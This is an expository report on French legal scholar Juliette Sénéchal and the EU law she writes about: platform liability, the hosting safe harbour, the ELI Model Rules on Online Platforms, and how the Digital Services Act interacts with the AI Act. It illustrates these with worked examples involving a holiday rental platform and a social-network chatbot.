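# Juliette Sénéchal on European Platform and AI Law

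## Juliette Sénéchal's career and the European laws she writes about

Juliette Sénéchal is a French professor of private law at the University of Lille who works on European law on digital services and artificial intelligence. She came to digital regulation from private law, which governs relations between private parties, mainly through contract and liability. Her later work covers model rules on the liability of online platforms, the EU's two large digital regulations and the manipulation of consumers. Readers need some familiarity with a handful of European laws to follow this work.

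She belongs to the University of Lille's law research centre, the CRDP, and to DReDIS, a Sorbonne research department for the law of intangibles. Both affiliations appear in her biography for *Consumers rights at the age of acceleration of digital innovation*, a panel she moderated in May 2026 at CPDP, a European conference on privacy and data protection. From 2023 to 2025 she was a delegate to SPIRALS, a project team at the Lille centre of Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science. Since 2025 she has been Inria's deputy scientific director for humanities and social sciences. In September 2025 she joined LOOP, a project in which lawyers work with psychiatrists, neuroscientists and computer scientists on closed-loop neurotechnologies, devices that read signals from the nervous system and adjust what they do in response.

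Part of the Inria post is getting these disciplines to talk to each other. In February 2026 she moderated a workshop between social scientists and computer scientists. Inria's *Program* for the day starts with a talk on consent and dark patterns (interfaces designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make), then covers trust in language models and the auditing of AI.

### From the contract for services to digital content

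Sénéchal took her doctorate at Lille in 2004 with a thesis on the *contrat d'entreprise*, the French contract for services, under which one person does a job for another for pay without being that person's employee or agent. According to the abstract, reproduced in Grafiati's *Dissertations / Theses on the topic 'Droit spécial des contrats'*, the trouble with this contract began when the drafters of the Civil Code of 1804 wrongly classified it as a contract of hire. Hire means making something available for a time, which is not what a builder or a doctor does. The contract never acquired a proper set of rules and became a residual category.

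Sénéchal (2014) returned to the problem in *Le contrat de services, un enjeu du mouvement européen de recodification*. The Code's only article on the general contract for services describes one party as undertaking "to do something" for the other at an agreed price. This can mean the activity or its result, and French courts have adopted both readings. Since 1911 they have held carriers to the result of bringing passengers through safely, but since 1936 they have required only conscientious care from doctors. Sénéchal proposed reserving the contract for services for work that the contractor designs around a client's specific need, and moving standardised services into a branch of the law of sale.

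In the same article, Sénéchal sorts contracts by their structure. She places the *contrat-souche*, roughly a "stem contract", between sale, which is a plain exchange, and the company contract, which pools resources. A *contrat-souche* is a lasting framework under which many exchanges follow one another, as in employment or distribution. A marketplace's standing agreement with its sellers seems to fit this group, but this is an extrapolation, since the article does not discuss platforms.

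Digital content is the better documented link between her work on contract law and her work on platforms. The 2014 article follows a 2011 European Commission proposal for a common sales law that would also have covered digital content and related services. A year later she published an article whose title raises the question of whether the contract for digital content is one notion or two. The later model rules on platforms address a question from the same field, when a platform should be liable for contracts that its suppliers conclude. She also continued to write about ordinary contract law. The University of Lille's repository lists only the title of her chapter on distance contracts, Sénéchal (2018), in *Les contrats conclus à distance*.

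### The 2016 expertise on digital content

In December 2015 the Commission proposed a directive on contracts for the supply of digital content, such as films, apps and cloud storage. While the member states negotiated the text in the Council of the EU, an office of the DGCCRF, the consumer and competition authority inside the French Ministry of the Economy, asked for outside expertise. Jurists from the network Trans Europe Experts worked with computer scientists from Inria, and a French contract law journal published their work in February 2017. The curriculum vitae of Natacha Sauphanor-Brouillaud, a professor of private law, lists her and Sénéchal as the coordinators. Sénéchal, then a lecturer (*maître de conférences*), was one of ten people who signed the part on data and one of twelve who signed the part on digital content, so the positions are the group's.

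The central dispute was over paying with data. The Commission's proposal accepted that a consumer may give data instead of money, but only data handed over "actively". A name typed into a registration form counted, but an IP address or the information in a cookie did not, even if the consumer had accepted the cookie. Pucheral, Anciaux and colleagues (2017), in *Dossier Contenus Numériques / Données*, objected that suppliers capture most data without the consumer's knowledge, and that a firm earning its money from such data would escape rules that bind a competitor charging a price. They wanted the directive to cover both kinds of data, with a presumption that where no money changes hands, the data are the payment. By the same reasoning, the e-mail address that a customer gives to a paid film rental service is not payment, because the supplier earns nothing from it.

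The proposal also accepted "non-personal" data as payment, but the computer scientists doubted that such data exist in this setting. For example, the time, place and camera model stored with an amateur's landscape photograph may well identify the photographer, even if the image itself identifies nobody. They cited Latanya Sweeney's 2002 finding that sex, postcode and date of birth together uniquely identify 87% of the US population.

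If nearly all the data are personal, the directive conflicts with data protection law. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person may withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time but cannot withdraw a price already paid. Pucheral and colleagues resolved this by giving data protection law priority wherever the two laws contradict each other; elsewhere, the consumer may invoke both. They also asked that consumers who end a contract get their data back in a structured, machine-readable and interoperable format, noting that a PDF would be of little use.

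On content, the group objected that the proposal used one name for both a thing and a service performed on it. With iTunes, for example, the music is data and the streaming is a service. Pucheral, Anciaux and colleagues (2017), in *Contenu numérique*, proposed renaming the directive to cover digital content and related digital services. The directive adopted in 2019 has "digital content and digital services" in its title, but this does not prove that the French expertise influenced it.

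They also wanted to include software built into goods such as cars and washing machines, which the proposal left out. Under the texts then being discussed, software pre-installed on a phone had a two-year guarantee, while an app the owner added later had a guarantee with no time limit. The group would have applied the digital content rules to both unless the defect was clearly in the hardware. A trader who could not show where the defect came from would bear the consequences.

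### Directives, regulations and the hosting safe harbour

A directive sets a result that each member state must reach through its own legislation. France implemented the 2019 digital content directive through an ordinance of September 2021. A regulation applies directly and in the same terms across the Union, without national legislation, and companies and individuals can rely on it in court.

The EU's rules on online liability have moved from a directive to a regulation. The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 required member states to shield hosts (services that store information for their users) from liability for that information under certain conditions. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a regulation of 2022, keeps those conditions almost word for word but protects hosts directly, as *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* explains. National courts had interpreted the old rules in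 conflicting ways, which was one reason for the change.

This protection, the hosting safe harbour, covers a host that has no actual knowledge of illegal content and, where someone claims damages, no awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once the host knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it.

Suppose a trader lists counterfeit trainers on a marketplace. The trader is liable as soon as the listing appears, but a safe harbour protects the marketplace, which gets thousands of new listings a day and has not noticed this one. The brand owner then sends a notice with a link and proof of the counterfeit, so the marketplace now knows about it. If it removes the listing promptly, it stays protected. If the listing is still up weeks later, the marketplace loses the safe harbour, and ordinary trademark law determines whether it is liable.

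Member states may not require hosts to monitor everything they store, which is why the marketplace could wait for the notice. The exemption does not apply when the user acts under the host's "authority or control", which is relevant to platforms that direct their suppliers closely.

### The active role test

The directive left open how much a host may do with its users' content before a court treats it as knowing what the content is. The EU Court of Justice addressed this in *Google v Louis Vuitton* (2010), a dispute over advertisers who used Louis Vuitton's trademarks as search keywords. The Court required hosts to be neutral, basing this on the preamble's description of activity that is "technical, automatic and passive". A host loses the safe harbour if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of the stored data or control over them. *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions*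 points out that the directive contains no neutrality test. The phrase the Court relied on comes from a passage about transmitting information and storing it temporarily, which does not describe hosting well.

A host can take payment and set its terms of service while remaining neutral, but it may lose that neutrality if it helps write the advertisement. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court held that a marketplace plays an active role when it optimises the presentation of particular offers or promotes them. So if the marketplace in the example had written the advertising copy for the trainers, it could have lost its protection before it received any notice.

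The test discouraged hosts from searching for illegal content on their own initiative, because doing so could make them look active. In *YouTube v Cyando* (2021), the Court removed some of the doubt. It held that voluntary detection tools do not in themselves make a host active, and that automatic indexing, a search function and personalised recommendations are not enough to show specific knowledge of illegal content. The DSA then added an article stating that a host does not lose the safe harbour solely because it investigates in good faith.

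The DSA places the active role test in its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles. Recitals do not bind in the way articles do, but courts use them to interpret unclear articles. Judges therefore still largely decide where the boundary lies, so a platform that ranks and promotes its sellers' offers cannot be sure in advance which side it falls on.

### The tiers of the DSA and the risk levels of the AI Act

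The safe harbour only determines when a host is *not* liable. Most of the DSA consists of duties of care, which apply whether or not any particular item is illegal, with more duties for certain types of service and for larger services.

| Tier | Examples | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| All intermediary services | Internet access providers | Contact points, clear terms, transparency reports |
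| Hosting services | Cloud storage | A system for receiving notices of illegal content, reasons for removals |
| Online platforms | Marketplaces, social networks | Complaint handling, labelled advertising, no dark patterns; marketplaces must also identify their traders |
| Very large platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) | Facebook, Amazon | Yearly assessment and reduction of systemic risks, independent audits |

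The duties accumulate, so a very large marketplace must meet all four sets, while small firms are exempt from most third-tier duties. The Commission supervises the top tier. In April 2023 it designated the first 17 platforms and two search engines, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. National regulators oversee the other services established in their territory.

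The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties according to what an AI system is used for. It bans a few uses, including social scoring and systems that manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. It allows high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness or serve as safety components in medical devices, but their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. For some other systems, the Act requires only transparency. Chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act adds almost no duties for most remaining uses, such as spam filtering.

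The Act's scheme is based on what AI is used for, which suits general-purpose models badly because they have many uses, so the Act gives them a separate chapter. All providers of these models must supply documentation and a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. The most capable models are classed as posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must also test them for dangers and report serious incidents. In the DSA, "systemic risk" instead refers to the society-wide effects of a very large service, such as harm to elections or public health.

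## When a platform should answer for its suppliers: the 2016 draft directive and the ELI Model Rules

The hosting safe harbour limits a platform's liability for what its users post. The rules on hosting do not settle who must remedy a breach of contract, such as when a customer pays for something and gets nothing usable. In 2015 and 2016, a group of European scholars drafted a directive on this problem. The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body in Vienna that drafts model legislation, then developed the draft into model rules that any legislature could adopt.

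### Sénéchal's part in the two texts

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Online Platforms* (2019) list Sénéchal as a member of the project team. She was not one of the five reporters, who moderated the discussions and wrote up the outcome. She is listed as attending three of the six project meetings, in Krakow (January 2017), Osnabrück (March 2018) and Aalborg (November 2018). The reporters call the text a common effort, and it does not attribute any particular rule to her.

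Her part in the earlier text, the Discussion Draft of a Directive on Online Intermediary Platforms, is unconfirmed. The ELI attributes the draft to a "Research Group on the Law of Digital Services" without listing its members.

Sénéchal knew the draft by the end of 2016. The programme in Calenda's *The role and responsibility of online platforms* (2016) lists her as a speaker on the competing definitions of an online platform at a Paris conference that November. Fryderyk Zoll, a law professor in Krakow and later an ELI reporter, presented the draft's liability rules that afternoon. In 2018 Sénéchal and Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, another speaker, published an edited volume with almost the same title as the conference. The ELI's reading list gives only citations for the volume and for Zoll's chapter, which is on platforms' responsibility when suppliers fail to perform. This report also has only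 the title of Sénéchal's 2016 article in a European journal of consumer law, *The Diversity of the Services provided by Online Platforms*. The full title also mentions the "specificity" of what users give in return for these services.

Sénéchal gives her own reasoning in her later contribution to *30 Years of the Single Market* (2022), by Pichonnaz, Wendehorst and colleagues. She writes that platforms target recommendations so finely that they may influence users' consent, and that they also sell extra services that can make them look like much more than neutral intermediaries.

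Her example is the marketplace for NFTs, unique tokens recorded on a blockchain and often linked to a digital artwork. The marketplace issues the token under one contract with its creator, then acts as intermediary under another whenever someone resells it. Sénéchal finds it strange that the maker of a thing should also be the standing intermediary for its sale and resale. She separates the two contracts before asking which law governs each, much as she had sorted contracts by structure in 2014. She expects consumer law to gain influence over the sale however courts classify it, but she does not say in this paper when the marketplace should be liable for a seller's failure, a question the two collective texts address directly.

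### The Discussion Draft

The Discussion Draft assumes three contracts. The customer and the supplier each have one with the platform for the use of the site. The third, for the goods or service, is between the supplier and the customer, and the platform is not a party to it. A site that only lists suppliers and sends customers to their websites falls outside the draft.

Under Article 11, the platform must tell customers, before they commit, that they are contracting with a supplier and not with the platform. It must also ensure that suppliers disclose whether they are traders, because consumer law applies only to contracts with traders. The starting rule in Article 16 is that a platform that presents itself prominently as an intermediary is not liable if a supplier fails to perform. In *Article 16*, his commentary on the provision, Zoll derives this rule from privity of contract, the principle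 that a contract has effects only between the parties who made it.

The same article lists four situations in which the platform may be liable after all:

- It leaves a supplier's misleading information online after receiving a notice about it. The platform may rely on its review system to correct the information, but then it must prove that the reviews did so effectively.
- Customers can reasonably rely on its predominant influence over the supplier.
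- It makes misleading statements of its own.
- It gives a guarantee, for instance about the quality of a supplier's goods.

Zoll admits that this scheme is somewhat incoherent. A platform that pays for its own false statement or its own guarantee is not answering for a supplier, so those two cases are not exceptions to Article 16. He also found that the draft does not say what a platform owes if it hides its role as an intermediary and so loses the protection of Article 16. Each member state could impose further liability, although the draft was meant to give the whole Union identical rules. Zoll proposed making such a platform jointly liable with the supplier. The research group discussed this in Osnabrück in March 2017 but reached no decision.

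Article 18, the draft's boldest provision, makes the platform jointly liable with the supplier for the supplier's failure to perform if the customer can reasonably rely on the platform having predominant influence over the supplier. This applies even if the platform has been open about its role. As Zoll explains for the parallel rule he proposed, the customer need not pursue the supplier first. A platform that has paid can recover the money from the supplier.

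### What the ELI Model Rules changed

Both texts list seven indicators of predominant influence. The lists overlap heavily, but the ELI removed one indicator, added another and tightened two.

| Indicator | Discussion Draft | ELI Model Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Place of contracting | Only through the platform | Same |
| Supplier's identity | Not an indicator | Platform withholds it until after the contract |
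| Payment | Platform can hold back customers' money | Platform uses only payment systems that allow this |
| Contract terms | Platform essentially determines them | Same |
| Price | Platform sets it | Same |
| Branding | Uniform image or trademark for suppliers | Removed |
| Marketing | Centred on the platform | Same |
| Monitoring | Platform promises to monitor suppliers (optional) | Platform promises to monitor them and to enforce standards beyond the law's requirements |

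The Discussion Draft listed criteria for predominant influence that "are to be considered" by courts, which the Model Rules changed to "may be considered". The European Law Institute comments that predominant influence is more apparent when more indicators are present, but that courts must weigh each case rather than apply the list mechanically.

The revised test is still awkward. It depends on what a customer can reasonably rely on, yet customers rarely know who wrote the supplier's terms or whether the platform can hold back a payment. At the end of its comments, the ELI also asks courts to decide whether there actually was a predominant influence, not whether there appeared to be one. A platform that tightly controls its suppliers but doesn't show this on its website could therefore win or lose depending on whether the judge looks at customer reliance or actual influence.

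Other changes favour the customer more clearly. The general statement of non-liability in Article 16 is gone. Article 19 closes the gap that Zoll identified. If a platform fails to say prominently that the contract is with a supplier, the customer has every remedy against the platform that they would have against the supplier. Consumer law does not apply to suppliers who are private individuals, but Article 21 lets a consumer claim from a liable platform as if the supplier were a business. A platform also cannot accept a seller's claim to be a private individual when the volume of sales suggests otherwise.

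The ELI widened the draft's scope to comparison sites, review sites and platforms that carry suppliers' advertisements. It also protected suppliers by normally requiring a platform to give notice before ending a supplier's contract: 30 days in the first year, 60 in the second and 90 after that. The draft let users take their reviews to a competitor when their contract ended. The Model Rules require the platform to offer this at least monthly, although the competitor need not accept the reviews.

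### A holiday flat under four sets of rules

Suppose a family pays €1,400 to rent a flat for a week through a platform. The platform sets the price, writes the rental terms and holds the money until after the family arrives. It states clearly throughout that the contract is with the owner, a private individual. The flat has no running water, so the family spends another €600 on a hotel.

The safe harbour matters if the family sues over the listing, for example because the photographs showed a working bathroom. A platform that did not know the photographs were false is protected unless a court finds that it played an active role. French courts have differed on whether Airbnb plays such a role. DDG, a French law firm, reports that France's highest civil court faulted an appeal court for not examining whether Airbnb had a decisive influence over listings and users' behaviour. In another dispute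 that DDG describes, a Paris court confirmed Airbnb's status as a hosting provider, although the landlord had pointed to its moderation and its instructions to hosts. Even if the safe harbour did not apply, the family would need a rule of national law that makes the platform liable for an unusable flat.

Under the Discussion Draft, a court would probably find that the platform has predominant influence, because it sets the price and terms and can hold back the payment, and the family could book only through its site. The family could then claim the €1,400 from the platform, even though it has been open about its role, which would normally protect it under Article 16. They could also claim the €600 if the applicable law gives them damages against the owner. Because the platform's liability is the same as the owner's, and the owner is not a trader, they would have to rely on general contract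 law.

Article 20 of the ELI Model Rules leads to the same finding, and Article 21 gives the family consumer remedies against the platform that it lacks against the owner. If the law requires the family to give notice of the problem, a message to the owner also counts as notice to the platform. If the platform had obscured the owner's role, Article 19 would have made it liable regardless of its influence.

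Article 6(3) of the DSA removes the safe harbour for liability under consumer law where a platform's presentation would lead an average consumer to believe that the platform itself, or someone under its "authority or control", provides the service. The platform named the owner, so the family can hardly say they thought the platform was the landlord. They might argue that its fixed prices and standard terms made the owner look like someone under its control. The recitals give this argument little support, because their examples are platforms that hide a trader's identity or market a product in their own name. Even if the argument succeeds, Article 6(3) only removes the platform's defence and does not give the family a claim for €1,400.

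The family's chances thus depend on whether the law has a rule that makes the platform liable. Both model texts have one, while the DSA leaves the matter to other EU and national law.

### Maultzsch's objection

Felix Maultzsch, a law professor in Frankfurt who sat on the ELI project's consultative committee, criticised the Discussion Draft in a 2018 article on the contractual liability of platforms. He welcomed strict duties to disclose the platform's role but rejected the further liability for predominant influence. He argued that this liability rests on economic influence and so does not fit established principles of contract law, which should also apply to the platform economy.

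This argument has force because a duty to perform a contract normally comes from a promise. A franchisor may dictate a restaurant's menu, prices and decor, yet a diner who gets a bad meal ordinarily has a contract only with the restaurant. The family in the example had also read a plain statement that their contract was with the owner. If the disclosure works as the draft intends, it is hard to see what promise by the platform they relied on.

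The ELI's legal precedents only partly answer the objection. In *Wathelet* (2016), the Court of Justice allowed a buyer to treat a garage as the seller of a used car because the garage had not properly told her that it was acting for a private owner. The case supports liability for concealment, which Maultzsch accepts. German law makes intermediaries liable if they claim a special degree of trust during negotiations, but the ELI concedes that its own rule goes further by making the platform liable for the performance of the contract itself. The ELI also cited *Oberdorf v Amazon*, a July 2019 ruling by a US appeal court that treated Amazon as the seller of a third party's product. The full court vacated that ruling the following month, and the case concerned an injury caused by a product, not a breach of contract.

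A better reply is that the customer may be relying on the platform. Busch (2026), in *The ELI Model Rules on Online Platforms*, a presentation by one of the reporters, calls Article 20 "reliance-based liability" and stresses that it does not interfere with general contract law. The family's contract is still with the owner, and the family gains an additional right against the platform. They may know that the flat belongs to a stranger and still book it because they expect the platform to control how the owner behaves. Disclosing the owner's name does not dispel that expectation, and the platform's marketing may encourage it.

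Earlier European legislation also set privity aside. Zoll points out that under the Package Travel Directive, the organiser is liable for the package whatever the contracts say, and a trader cannot avoid liability by calling itself an intermediary. He argues that platforms and suppliers who share the profits of a contract should share its risks. Because the platform has a right to recover from the supplier, it is left mainly with losses from suppliers who cannot pay or have disappeared.

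This reply shows that a legislature could reasonably adopt Article 20, but Maultzsch seems to be right that existing contract law does not already contain the rule. The legislature would be choosing who should carry the risk of a bad supplier. There is a good case for choosing the platform where it sets the price and holds the money, since it can refund the customer and withhold payment from the owner. The case is much weaker where the only evidence is a prominent brand.

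### The model rules and later EU law

EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reported that Aneta Wiewiórowska-Domagalska, another of the reporters, presented the Discussion Draft to a working group of the European Parliament's consumer protection committee. This does not show that the draft influenced EU legislation. In her chapter of the 2022 collection by Pichonnaz and colleagues, she writes that the ELI graded a platform's liability by its control over the contract, whereas the EU amended existing laws and added new instruments.

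The DSA's recitals give the example of a platform that withholds a trader's identity or contact details until after the contract is concluded. This matches an indicator in Article 20 of the Model Rules almost word for word. The DSA's drafters may have borrowed it, but they do not credit the ELI in the text.

The 2024 Product Liability Directive uses the DSA's test of appearance. It replaces a 1985 directive that makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. In the same collection, Bernhard Koch, a law professor in Innsbruck, explained that the old law needed revision because it assumed that manufacturers lose control of a product when they sell it, which is no longer true of anything that receives software updates. The new directive expressly covers software.

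A platform can become liable under the directive as a last resort. Suppose a phone charger from a seller outside the EU sets fire to a kitchen, and the victim cannot identify a manufacturer, importer or other primarily responsible business in the Union. If the platform presented the sale in the way Article 6(3) of the DSA describes, the victim can ask it to name such a business or its own supplier, and the platform is liable if it fails to do so within a month. It avoids liability by naming one, whereas under Article 20 of the Model Rules a platform with predominant influence stays liable even if it clearly identifies the supplier. The directive also compensates only certain harms, such as injury and damage to other property, so it does not help the buyer of a charger that does not work or the family with the waterless flat.

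In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the Court of Justice relied instead on data protection law. An unknown person had placed an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, and so shared responsibility under the GDPR for how and why the data were used. It could not use the safe harbour to avoid those duties. Before publication, such an operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe. If not, it must refuse publication unless that person has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies.

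The Model Rules are milder here because they do not require the check before publication that the Court now requires. Under Article 8, a platform has no general duty to monitor its users, but it must act once it has credible evidence of serious wrongdoing. Article 27 lets outsiders, such as the woman in this case, complain free of charge, after which the platform must take reasonable steps to prevent further harm. Russmedia's quick removal might well have satisfied both articles.

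## How the Digital Services Act and the AI Act fit together

In *Russmedia*, one advertisement fell under two EU laws, and the stricter one decided the case. Platforms that use AI can expect similar overlaps, because the DSA and the AI Act can both apply to the software that ranks, recommends and now writes what users see. Sénéchal published a book chapter on the DSA in 2023 and an article on the AI Act in March 2024.

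### Her chapter on the DSA and her article on the AI Act

The chapter grew out of a symposium in Douai in December 2022. The programme, Université Catholique de Lyon's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* (2022), lists her talk as "AI regulation in the Digital Services Act and consumer protection". The printed version, Sénéchal's *AI regulation in the Digital Services Act and consumer protection* (2023), is 26 pages long and adds the subtitle "from DSA I to DSA II". The University of Lille's repository has the citation but not the text. A bookseller's contents list, Libeurop's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, puts "DSA I" and "DSA II" in quotation marks but does not explain them, so their meaning is unconfirmed.

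The contents list shows that the editors placed the chapter in a part on how EU market law regulates AI, before a separate part on the AI Act. Treating the DSA as a law on AI needs some justification because, according to MediaLaws' *Recalibrating Platforms' AI Systems*, the DSA does not explicitly mention AI, though it refers several times to algorithms and automated systems.

The article appeared in *Dalloz actualité*, a French legal news service, on 11 March 2024, two days before the European Parliament approved the AI Act. Its title describes the "final – provisional –" version of the Act as a three-headed hydra. Ho-Dac (2024), in *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)*, cites it among the first commentaries on the final text but does not say what the heads are. Ho-Dac, a law professor who co-edited the 2023 book, divides the Act into three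 bodies of rules: harmonised rules for AI systems, public supervision, and support for innovation. Nothing connects this division to Sénéchal's image.

Sénéchal's thinking about overlapping laws is easier to follow in two other texts from 2023, an article on medical robots that she wrote alone and a draft code that she wrote with six scholars. The article is noticeably more favourable to overlapping laws than the code is.

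### Recommender systems and systemic risk in the DSA

A recommender system is software that suggests or ranks what users see, such as a video feed or a list of products. Article 27 of the DSA requires online platforms, other than small ones, to set out the main parameters of these systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most important criteria and give reasons for their relative weight. A video app might disclose that it ranks clips mainly by how long similar users watched them. The article does not require the app to offer more than one ranking, but if the app offers several, users must be able to switch between them at any time, in the part of the interface where the ranking appears.

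Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A chronological feed would qualify. The article does not make that version the default, which leaves platforms room to make it inconvenient. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a non-profiled feed once they had chosen it. A summary published with DSA Observatory's *Two Stories of DSA Data (Non)-Access from an NGO perspective* calls the case an important early example of private enforcement of the DSA.

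Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA concern the effects of the whole service. A very large platform must assess its systemic risks every year, and also before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on them. The DSA lists these risks as the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health, minors and victims of gender-based violence. The platform must consider how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data contribute to each risk. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks, which may include redesigning an interface or testing and changing an algorithm.

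Elections show why the DSA's drafters covered more than illegal content. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* points to Poland's last presidential election, which was decided by a margin of 1.8%, and argues that feeds optimised for engagement reward emotionally charged stories that hostile actors can exploit. Most such posts are lawful, so a notice-and-removal system would not cover them. Article 34 of the DSA does, but the platform makes the first assessment of its own product and chooses among the possible remedies. Much therefore depends on whether the Commission can check the platform's work. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency gives the Commission technical help. In *Recommender systems research under the EU's Digital Services Act and AI Act*, Vinagre, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2024) describe the centre's role as scientific support for supervising the largest services.

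### Product safety, fundamental rights and general-purpose models

Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act is based mainly on EU product safety law, which takes much the same approach to products such as lifts and toys. Legislation sets essential requirements, technical standards supply the detail, the manufacturer shows that the product conforms before selling it, and public authorities monitor the market afterwards. Ho-Dac explains that the Act applies this method to high-risk AI but widens the idea of risk beyond health and safety to include fundamental rights and Union values such as democracy and the rule of law.

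Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that this combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. An engineer can test in advance whether a lift cable holds its load, but whether recruitment software treats an applicant unfairly depends on the job, the other applicants and the employer's reasons. A court may also have to balance one right against another. Software that meets every technical standard for accuracy could still discriminate against a particular person.

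If a provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk, Article 6(3) may also let it take the system out of the high-risk class, even though the system belongs to a listed area such as employment. The strict rules then don't apply. Ho-Dac questions whether the legislature needed to give providers so much discretion.

Negotiators added the chapter on general-purpose models late, after ChatGPT had become popular. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes it as a parallel regime attached to a law that had been technologically neutral and based on context of use. It doubts that the computing power used in training, the chapter's main test for systemic risk, is sufficient or even necessary for estimating how dangerous a model is. Ho-Dac thinks the contrast between the full regime for high-risk systems and the fragmentary rules for everything else gives the impression of a regulatory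 gap.

Social media feeds fall into that gap. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed classing the recommender systems of very large social networks as high-risk, but the final AI Act left them out. Matteo Fabbri devotes a section of his doctoral thesis to whether this was a missed opportunity. The omission matters less because the DSA already covers those feeds through Articles 27, 34 and 38. It looks more like a division of labour between the two laws than an oversight, although no one has to show that a feed is safe before it goes live, whereas the provider of a high-risk system would have to.

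### A chatbot on a very large social network

Suppose a social network with 60 million monthly users in the EU adds an in-app chatbot that answers questions and suggests posts to read. The chatbot runs on the network's own general-purpose model, which took more than 10^25 operations to train. A week before an election, the chatbot starts giving voters the wrong polling date.

| Provision | What the network must do | Who enforces it |
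|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess the chatbot's effect on elections and other systemic risks, then reduce them | Commission |
| DSA, Article 27 | Explain how the chatbot selects posts | Commission or national regulator |
| DSA, Article 38 | Offer suggestions without profiling | Commission |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Make clear to users that they are dealing with a machine | AI Office, a part of the Commission |
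| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Document the model, test it for systemic risks, report serious incidents | AI Office |

The AI Act's high-risk rules probably do not apply to this chatbot, because they cover AI intended to influence votes and it is a general assistant that makes mistakes. Its provider therefore has no duty under those rules to prove its accuracy before launch, and the pressure to correct the polling date it gives comes mainly from the DSA.

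The two laws overlap on systemic risk. Karathanasis's *AI Act and DSA* places that risk in the model under the AI Act and in the platform under the DSA. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon falls naturally under the AI Act, while a wrong polling date posted on a platform falls under the DSA. Both laws could cover convincing political falsehoods in 24 languages, since the model produces them and the platform distributes them.

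Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a very large platform embeds an AI model in its service, the DSA's risk management framework applies, and the platform should be presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act. The presumption fails if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This sensibly avoids assessing the same problem twice, but no article of the Act contains the presumption. A recital cannot create an exemption by itself, so a platform would be unwise to rely on its DSA assessment alone. The Commission handles cases under both laws, but through separate procedures with separate maximum fines. The maximum under the DSA is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Under the AI Act, the maximum for the provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of that turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

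Enforcement becomes more divided if the network licenses its model from another company. CERRE describes a value chain with three layers: the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer or other operator. The outside company would answer to the AI Office for the model. The network would answer to the Commission for its platform and, under the 2024 text of the AI Act, to a national authority for the chatbot's transparency. The Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 would remove one of these divisions by having the AI Office supervise AI systems built into very large platforms. The network would still have to assess risks created by a model it did not train, using documentation written by the model's provider.

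The two acts overlap, but they also leave gaps. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act applies to systems that suggest or rank specific information. It seems to cover a chatbot that lists ten posts, but one that merges the posts into a single answer is harder to classify, even if it uses the same personal data. The hosting safe harbour probably does not cover an answer generated by the network's own model, but losing that defence does not give a misled voter a claim.

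Most of the DSA duties in the table do not apply to a standalone chatbot, because it answers one person privately, while the DSA defines an online platform as one that disseminates information to the public. According to Recital 119 of the AI Act, a chatbot may work as a search engine if it searches, in principle, all websites and combines the results. Articles 34 and 35 would then apply to it once it had enough users. They would not apply to an equally popular chatbot that never searched the web, although it could give out the same wrong date.

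### How serious is the incoherence?

Arroyo, Busch and colleagues (2023), a group that included Sénéchal, drafted the e-commerce book of a proposed European business code. Writing in *Droit du commerce électronique* in September 2023, they complained that digital law is a profusion of rules that are sometimes technically outdated and sometimes contradictory, particularly in their definitions. A large marketplace can have separate duties as an "online intermediation service" under a 2019 regulation on fairness towards business users, as an online platform under the DSA, and as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition-focused law on the largest platforms.

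The group set out to harmonise this law but largely reproduced it. It kept the overlapping labels because too many duties depend on them, but called on the legislature to rework them. It also copied most substantive rules, including the DSA articles on recommender systems and systemic risk, with little change. Its members thought it unrealistic to reopen compromises that the EU institutions had just reached. This suggests that the overlap comes more from politics than from careless drafting, and that a tidier code would not remove it unless the institutions agreed to give something up.

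The draft adds another overlap. Its rule on platforms with "decisive influence" over a transaction resembles the predominant influence rule in the ELI Model Rules. It also copies Article 6(3) of the DSA, on platforms that appear to be the supplier. In a drafting note, Arroyo and colleagues say that the DSA provision makes their rule unnecessary but that keeping it does no harm. They understate the difference, because only the decisive influence rule gives the customer a claim, and deleting it would have removed that remedy.

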